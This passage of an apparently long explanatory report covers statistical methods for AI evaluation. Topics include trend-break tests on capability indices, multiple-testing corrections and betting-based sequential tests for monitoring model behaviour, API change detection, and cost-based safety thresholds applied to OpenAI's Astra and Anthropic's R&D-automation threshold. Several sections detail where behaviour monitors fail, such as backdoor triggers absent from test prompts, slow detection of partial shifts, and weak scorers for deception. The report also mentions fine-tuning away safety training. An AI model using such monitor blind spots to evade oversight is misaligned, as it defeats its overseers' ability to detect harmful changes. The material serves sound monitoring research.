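The lower value wins. With 17 scores, each extra parameter costs 2 points on AIC and 2.8 on BIC.

Counting the break date T as one more parameter may not penalize the search for it enough. An analyst who tries many dates is likely to find one where chance has produced a bend, just as a developer who tests 20 skills is likely to find one that seems to have improved. However, a Bonferroni correction for every date would be far too strict, because moving the break by a day hardly changes the fit, so the dates aren't separate tests. A better check is to simulate many datasets that follow a straight line, repeat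 the whole search on each, and count how often the best break improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The research organization Epoch AI used this kind of analysis on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a break in the trend. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterward.

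A straight line explains about 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, and adding the break raises this to 96.5%. Epoch converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the break. It gets a larger evidence ratio, 13.5, from its AIC values, but the usual correction for small samples would reduce that to between two and four, depending on how one counts the parameters.

If April 8, 2024 had been chosen in advance, the p-value for the change in slope would be about 0.007. Correcting for the search over dates raises it to roughly 0.04, under an approximation that treats the models' deviations from the trend as independent. This is still evidence of a change, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.007 would be.

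Epoch also resampled its data and repeated the analysis. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The model with a break had the lower AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages show that the result doesn't depend on one or two AI models. They aren't false-alarm rates, because every resample comes from data that already contain the break.

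Epoch left a comparison with smooth acceleration for later, but its published scores are enough for a simple one. The table adds two other curves fitted to the same 17 records and extends each curve to June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Prediction for June 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Smooth acceleration (quadratic) | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 |
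| Two joined lines, break in April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 |
| Two separate lines, split in September 2024 | 4 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 161.1 |

The straight line was nearly six points too low for the new record and also too low for the four other records set after the original data ended, which supports the claim that progress sped up. But smooth acceleration predicted the new record about as well as a break did, and the BIC values favor the April break over smooth acceleration by a factor of only about two. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it did so on a particular date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly describes a single break as a simple scenario and says that real accelerations may be more continuous.

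The early scores are another reason for caution. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those came within about three months, when the record rose by nearly 15 points. Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, but reports that leaving them out doesn't change its conclusions much.

### What caused the change

Epoch noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The dates don't fit perfectly. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, several weeks after the end of Epoch's interval for the break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection about METR's time horizons, where its author puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and finds several models without built-in reasoning on it. (Epoch, fitting METR's data, put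 the break in October.)

Part of the mismatch may come from fitting two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth, the fitted curve would bend before the jump to reach the higher scores. The fit in the last row of the table allows a jump at the release of o1. It matches the data slightly better than the fit with an April break, using the same number of parameters, and the estimated jump is about five points.

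Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset and checking how well they predicted the next six months. This avoids choosing a penalty for complexity, because a curve that follows the noise usually predicts badly. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

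Reasoning still doesn't explain the whole change in pace. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record for non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Either something else was also speeding up progress, or GPT-4 was so far above the trend that the following year looked unusually slow. Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes made around the same time.

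The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The other three draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately trained models on these subjects, where computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

A forum post, *General capability*, questions whether the slope of a capability index such as Epoch's is meaningful. The distance between two scores depends on assumptions in the model that produced them, as with IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. Compressing the upper part of Epoch's scale could remove the bend without changing the order of the models. This objection applies less to METR's time horizons, where Epoch found a 40% acceleration, because hours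 have a meaning outside the benchmark. But Epoch measured that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling is a straight line. In plain hours, the same doubling would look like continual acceleration.

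## How can many behaviours be monitored without constant false alarms?

Like an analyst who searches many dates for a break in a trend, a developer who monitors a deployed model runs many tests, and each one could raise a false alarm. The developer tests many behaviors, such as rudeness, refusals and translation skill, and retests each one whenever new data arrive.

### How false alarms multiply

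If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of giving no alarm. The chance that twenty independent tests all give no alarm is only 36% (0.95²⁰), so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Testing one behavior repeatedly also raises the rate. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* describes a researcher who finds nothing significant after ten trials, goes on to 20, then 30, and stops when the result is finally significant. Each look gives luck another chance. The rate rises more slowly than it does across separate behaviors, because successive looks share most of their data. The table assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level after each equal batch, using all the data so far:

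| Looks at the data | False-alarm rate, one behavior | At least one false alarm, 20 independent behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 8% | 82% |
| 5 | 14% | 95% |
| 10 | 19% | 99% |
| 20 | 25% | over 99% |

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns people who monitor deployed models that a false alarm is certain eventually if there is no limit on how many times they check.

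### Correcting for many tests

With 20 behaviours, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the behaviours are related.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer behaviours. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit.

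The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms. To keep that rate at or below 5% across 20 behaviours, it compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/20, the next smallest with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. The developer finds the largest p-value within its limit, then flags that behaviour and every one with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.

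Suppose seven of the 20 p-values are below 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0065 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 0.021 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |
| 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 |

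Bonferroni flags two behaviours, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. A hierarchical model is another option, but its shrinkage can hide damage to a single skill.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but also increases the number of real changes missed. If a test has 80% power at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers its power to 41%, and the developer needs about 1.9 times as many questions to get back to 80%. With the original number of questions, a correction for several thousand tests lowers the power to about 5%.

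### Thirty-two flags in 4,848 comparisons

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a question or should pass it to a stronger system. They then checked whether this training had changed which questions the models could solve. With two models, two trained copies of each, and 1,212 questions (490 in mathematics and 722 in programming), they had 4,848 comparisons.

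For each comparison, the original and the trained copy both attempted the question 32 times, and the researchers compared their success counts using Fisher's exact test. With the false discovery rate held to 5%, 32 comparisons counted as changes, all in programming. We should expect one or two of those changes to be false alarms. Without a correction, chance could have produced up to about 240 false alarms.

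Yang and colleagues warn that a comparison without a flag doesn't prove that the two success rates are equal, because 32 attempts may not reveal a small change. Large changes could also have been missed. With 32 flags, the p-value limit is about 0.0003, so if the original solved a question in 16 of its 32 attempts, the trained copy would be flagged only if it solved the question at least 30 times or at most twice. By a rough calculation, the test would miss a rise in the true success rate from 50% to 75% more than nine times in ten. The Bonferroni correction would have required 32 successes or none.

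Their better evidence of stability comes from combining the questions. They counted a question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, and this label changed in 4.5% of comparisons, compared with about 5.4% expected from chance alone. In each of the eight settings, the data rule out more than about two or three percentage points of change beyond what chance would produce, but they don't show which questions changed.

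For a separate analysis with only seven tests, the researchers used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. That is sensible when readers may rely on any one of the results.

### When a missed change costs more

Suppose one of the 20 behaviors has changed, and each test has 80% power before any correction. The developer can expect about 0.95 false alarms and has a 20% chance of missing the change. Bonferroni correction reduces the expected false alarms to about 0.05 but raises the chance of a miss to 59%. In this example, the correction is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

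For a dangerous behaviour, a false alarm may lead to a few days of retesting, while a missed change could lead to the release of a version that helps people do serious harm. Strict correction is therefore a poor default for detecting danger, as critics of OpenAI's 2024 biology study argued, although it is the cautious choice when claiming that danger is absent. A safety team could use Benjamini–Hochberg with a much higher limit, such as 50%, if it is willing to investigate two flags for each real change.

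Retesting is often better than either choice. The developer flags behaviours at the ordinary 5% level, then retests only the flagged ones on fresh questions. Both tests flag an unchanged behaviour 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time, the same rate as with Bonferroni. If both tests have 80% power, the developer detects a real change 64% of the time, compared with 41% under Bonferroni, and needs new questions for only about two behaviours.

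### Wald's sequential test

These corrections require a fixed number of tests, but a monitor may run indefinitely. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for data that arrive one observation at a time.

The test compares two exact hypotheses, for example that the new version wins 50% of flips (no change) or 60% (an improvement). The developer starts with a ratio of 1. After a gain, they multiply it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After a loss, they multiply it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. They then compare the ratio with two limits:

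upper limit = (1 − β)/α, lower limit = β/(1 − α)

Here α is the false-alarm rate and β is the rate of missed changes. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The developer declares an improvement if the ratio reaches 16, declares no change if it falls to 0.21, and otherwise waits for another flip.

By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 95 flips on average if the true win rate is 60%, and about 66 if nothing has changed. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 150 flips for the same error rates. The 50 gains and 30 losses in the 500-question table give a ratio of 1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or 11.3. The developer would keep testing unless the ratio had already crossed a limit.

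The stated error rates apply only to the two chosen win rates, and developers seldom know how large a change to expect. The test can also end with a result of "no change", after which it won't detect later changes.

### A bet against "no change"

Betting-based tests avoid both problems. Suppose the developer starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each flip, bets 20% of it at even odds that the new version will win:

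| Flip | Stake | Result | Wealth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | Gain | $1.20 |
| 2 | $0.24 | Gain | $1.44 |
| 3 | $0.29 | Loss | $1.15 |
| 4 | $0.23 | Gain | $1.38 |
| 5 | $0.28 | Gain | $1.66 |

With this stake, the developer's wealth equals Wald's ratio. But they can change the stake, or bet on losses, as long as they decide before seeing the next flip. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair and the average wealth stays at one dollar. A bettor who quits on reaching $20 can succeed at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed a dollar. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, in general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. The developer can therefore check after every flip, stop at any time, and declare a change at $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

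This freedom somewhat reduces the test's power. After the 80 flips, the developer has $11.30, too little to declare a change, even though the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.033. No constant stake would have left more than $12.50. If the true win rate is 62.5%, the best constant stake takes about 95 flips on average to reach $20.

Betting too much can hide a real change. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the true success rate is 55% but the alternative hypothesis is 80%. Someone who uses that alternative to bet against a 50% rate stakes 60% of their wealth each round. They win more often than they lose, but their wealth typically shrinks by about 14% each round. It is safer to start with small stakes and adjust them to the data.

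To monitor 20 behaviors with the same method, the developer can split the dollar into five-cent bets, one on each behavior, and declare a change when their total value reaches $20. If only one behavior has changed, its bet must grow 400-fold, just as under Bonferroni, but weaker signals from several behaviors can add up. When several bets reach $20 together, the developer can conclude that something has changed but can't tell which behavior it was.

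### Shifts in toxicity and translation

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, believe theirs is the first use of sequential testing for this problem. They give the original model and the current one the same prompt, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network then places the bet. It has learned from earlier batches a function φ that tends to be higher for the original model's scores. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by

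(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε

The size of φ is always below one half, so the wealth can't become negative. Because the network uses whole distributions of scores, it can detect that a model has become more extreme even if its average score stayed the same.

The tolerance parameter ε lets a developer ignore small changes. The test divides the bettor's wealth by e^ε at each bet, so the bettor can make money only if φ separates the two distributions by more than ε on average. A tolerance of 0.0038 reduces the bettor's wealth by about 0.4% per prompt, or by a factor of 45 over 1,000 prompts.

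In the toxicity experiments, the researchers removed the safety training from three models of seven or eight billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. More heavily altered checkpoints took fewer prompts to detect. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

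They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and all five copies became more toxic. The most toxic of them, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a copy that someone had deliberately made less likely to refuse. The test flagged all five copies every time when the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the model's sampling settings. It rarely flagged a copy when the tolerance was near that copy's true distance from the original.

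For translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. They compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Aya's average translation score was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.17, and the test detected the difference within 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. With larger Llama and Aya models, the average scores were 0.08 and 0.12, but the test detected no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding examples had improved the larger Llama so much that the tolerance was more than eight times as wide as for the smaller models. A tolerance based on prompting can therefore cause the test to miss a substantial change in performance.

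Richter and colleagues also repeated the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms against at most one, which is weak evidence that the betting test gives fewer. A standard test repeated 160 times should give false alarms roughly 40% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may have done better than that because it treats paired answers to the same prompt as independent, which makes it too cautious.

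The betting test needs a reliable scoring program, which is hard to build for behaviors such as deception. It is also likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, if none of the prompts contains the trigger. And it can't set a separate tolerance for each of several behaviors, so the researchers suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction when that is needed.

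### Monitors since 2025

*Who Drifted* (2026) applies betting to evaluations graded by an AI judge, in which a change in scores may come from the judge. On two datasets where nothing had changed, a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the data streams. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, stayed within its false-alarm limit but needed calibration data and missed one subtle change. The betting test also stayed within its limit, but without calibration data, and it detected every change the researchers tried.

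Betting tests can be slow to detect changes that affect only some inputs. Farran found that a betting-type monitor for probability forecasts took much longer than rival methods to detect such changes. He also points out that the date of an alarm isn't the date of the change, which his monitor estimates separately.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with auditors who choose each new test after seeing earlier results. It tests two null hypotheses: that the system has no failure modes, and that the auditor will find one. The audit can therefore end in a failure, a pass or an inconclusive result.

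### Unannounced changes behind an API

Customers who use a model through a provider's online interface (API) usually can't see whether the provider has altered the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

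*You've Changed* (2025) detects changes by comparing text features such as word counts and the share of long words. A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some APIs return for possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and use a permutation test to compare the average log probabilities at two times. The test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning in models they had altered themselves. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

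The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for up to several months. They ran about 375,000 hourly tests, so a 5% significance level would have produced some 19,000 false alarms. They instead required the test statistic to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also to exceed a fixed minimum. This left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many other changes the threshold missed.

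Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can alter the answer. To find them, the researchers sent many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that gave different answers. For most of the APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

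These monitors can also react to new hardware or software that leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. They are most useful for deciding when to run a full evaluation.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Many Bayesians think it doesn't matter why someone stopped collecting data. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* quotes a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Jimmie Savage. They accepted that a researcher who keeps testing until the result is significant will eventually reject any exact null hypothesis, even a true one. But they held that the data mean the same as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start. The decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, so it affects the probability of those data equally under every hypothesis and cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

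A result that was so easy to get is poor evidence by Mayo's severity standard. This objection is strong against repeated p-values but weaker against Bayes factors. If the developer fixes the prior in advance, the Bayes factor against "no change" equals the wealth of a bettor who spreads a dollar over all the win rates the alternative allows. If nothing has changed, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's result. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* simulated aggressive stopping with up to 500 observations and found that a likelihood-ratio test at this threshold gave false alarms 4.2% of the time.

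Credible intervals don't have this protection. A developer who uses a uniform prior and keeps testing until the 95% interval excludes a 50% win rate will eventually get that result, even if the versions are identical. A Bayesian can fairly object that the uniform prior was wrong because it gave "no change" no probability of its own, but that doesn't help a customer who sees only the final interval. A betting test or a Bayes factor is the better choice when the model may well be unchanged.

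Stopping early also exaggerates the size of a change, because the developer tends to stop just after chance has made the change look larger. Once a monitor raises an alarm, the developer should measure the change again on new questions.

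## When should a suspected change trigger a safety decision?

Retesting a suspected change on new questions takes time, and a developer may have to decide whether to release a model before the results are clear. Adding safeguards or delaying the launch may prove unnecessary, but releasing the model as planned may put a dangerous version into use.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the version is dangerous. Adding safeguards to a harmless version is a false alarm, with cost F. Releasing a dangerous version without them is a miss, with cost M (the harm the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they cost). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of not acting is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means

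p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real change is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the change is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 0.1% if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

A low threshold can make the choice of prior less important. In the earlier example with 100 old failures on a dangerous task and 3 passes in 50 new trials, the probability that the success rate was above 5% ranged from 5.3% to 75%, depending on how much weight the old trials got. If the threshold for adding safeguards is a 4.8% probability, the decision is to add them under all of those priors.

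The rule can also require a lot of evidence before the developer can decide not to act. With a uniform prior, 50 failures in 50 trials leave a 7.3% probability that the success rate is above 5%, so the developer should still act. The probability falls below the threshold only after 59 failures in a row.

Nobody can precisely estimate the harm from a miss that might contribute to an epidemic, but the rule requires only a rough ratio of that harm to the harm from a false alarm. A more serious problem is that the developer bears most of the losses from false alarms, through delays and lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from misses. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. The ratio also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. It can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published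 weights.

### Why this is not a 5% significance level

A 5% significance level limits how often a test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The decision rule instead sets a threshold on the probability that the version is dangerous, given the data. That threshold is close to 5% here only because a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose the old version failed all 50 dangerous tasks and the new one passes two. A one-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the evaluator wouldn't reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. But with a uniform prior, the probability that the new version's true success rate is above 5% is 53%. Even if the evaluator counts the old version's failures at full weight as evidence about the new one, the probability is 11%, more than twice the threshold for acting.

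Under the cost rule, a significant result does not always justify action. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a significant result is 16 times as likely when a version is dangerous as when it is not. If only one version in 1,000 is dangerous, a significant result raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 1.6%, which may justify a retest but not a delayed release.

With the same test and costs, the result can affect the decision only if the prior probability of danger is between about 0.3% and 19%. Below that range, even a significant result leaves the probability under the threshold. Above it, the developer should add safeguards without waiting for the test, because a non-significant result wouldn't bring the probability below the threshold.

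### Putting the costs into a test

An evaluator can express the same priorities in a Neyman–Pearson test by choosing error rates according to how bad each error is. Suppose a harmless version passes 1% of dangerous tasks, a dangerous one passes 10%, and the evaluation has 50 tasks. The last column of the table assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 20 to a miss, and assumes that one version in ten is dangerous.

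| Raise an alarm at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more passes | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.37 |
| 2 or more passes | 8.9% | 3.4% | 0.15 |
| 3 or more passes | 1.4% | 11.2% | 0.24 |
| 4 or more passes | 0.2% | 25.0% | 0.50 |

Raising an alarm at two passes gives the lowest expected loss. The probability that the version is dangerous is 10% after two passes, which is high enough to justify an alarm, but only 1% after one. Two passes are not significant at the conventional 5% level, but requiring three would raise the expected loss by about 60%.

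The evaluator can keep the 5% level by making "the version is dangerous" the null hypothesis, as in the tests for zero successes. The level then limits misses instead of false alarms. Of the rules in the table that miss at most 5% of dangerous versions, the one that triggers only after two passes gives far fewer false alarms than the others.

The two approaches sometimes lead to different decisions. If only one version in 1,000 were dangerous, the rule with the lowest expected loss would be to wait for four passes, but an evaluator who had fixed the miss rate at 5% would still raise an alarm at two. Neyman and Pearson's error rates reflect how plausible the danger is only if the evaluator considers this when choosing them.

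### A series of small gains

Developers rarely publish a cost ratio or a formal null hypothesis, but their decisions often imply one. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this classification to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In effect, OpenAI treated "the model is High" as the null hypothesis and didn't reject it.

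The test results were mixed. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other OpenAI model tested but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure papers. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time. The comparison also favors the agent somewhat, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

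Experts therefore had a large role. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent without safeguards, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small gains can add up to cross it. This is statistically sound. Suppose five successive releases each gain two points on a 500-question benchmark, and 16% of answers flip between releases. Each comparison with the previous release has only 20% power, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none of the five is significant, although the total gain is ten points. Comparing the fifth release with the original version would almost certainly detect that gain.

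OpenAI also warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow on small evaluations. It calculated them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason when it classified gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, as High. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this approach to other developers. The cost rule also supports the approach, because the rule requires a probability above a threshold, not definitive evidence.

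### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI used a similar standard for its model Astra in August 2026. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinions, but gave no scores, intervals or probabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

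An evaluator can never completely rule out a capability, so "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% probability or a 60% one. The decision is easier to defend than the wording, because acting on a false suspicion would have lost OpenAI some weeks of work, while missing a real capability could have left a powerful hacking tool poorly secured.

Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because that score might reflect contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks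 on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

A single verified attack shows that Astra can carry out such attacks, but the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI described expert-led attacks on only two. Deciding that these results were enough required expert judgement. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections.

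### A doubling in the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that automate AI research. The company's models meet it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if such automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. To judge the speedup, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy's definition of a doubling, which is as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two.

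Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the company did not observe such a doubling. The implied null hypothesis is that the pace has not doubled, the opposite of OpenAI's precautionary approach. Noisier data then make it harder to conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), so Anthropic called them statistically indistinguishable. It calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If it drew the subsets without replacement and didn't rescale the results, the intervals are too narrow, because the subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, this method would give intervals about half the proper width.

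Anthropic also used internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. The most important factor in its overall conclusion was its staff's experience. They had used Opus 5 extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a private supplement that included some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring.

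METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn investigating the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

This interval excludes a ratio of one, so progress has accelerated. But it includes values on both sides of two, so an evaluator can't reject either the hypothesis that the pace has less than doubled or the hypothesis that it has at least doubled. The verdict therefore depends on which hypothesis is the null. A normal approximation on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 40% probability that the ratio is above two. If missing a doubling is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 33%, so a 40% probability is enough to act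 on.

Experts disagreed about what the figures meant. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had already been crossed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, it was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

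Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, and forecasts are useful because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has acknowledged that it once recognized an acceleration only after it had happened.

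Outsiders can't check those forecasts, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be right, but the redactions leave readers relying on the judgement of people who have seen the data.

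### Fixed triggers and overall judgement

The best argument for deciding in advance what number triggers safeguards is the pressure at launch. In a post for METR, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory points out that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. A team facing a launch date can nearly always find a reason to discount an unwelcome result. If the team has already agreed on the trigger, discounting the result means arguing against its own earlier decision.

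The researcher recommends deciding early which results would require safeguards, and building the safeguards before such a result appears, since development can take months. This means setting two triggers, because a fairly low probability of danger can justify starting to build safeguards, while imposing them on every user may require a higher one. The researcher also suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use for each release.

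Numerical triggers stop being useful when models outgrow the tests, because they keep firing even though a high score means very little. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability with a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. On a task to make code run faster, a 300-fold speedup counted as equivalent to 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 reached 449-fold. Passing these tasks doesn't show that a model can do research, so Anthropic no longer relies on them.

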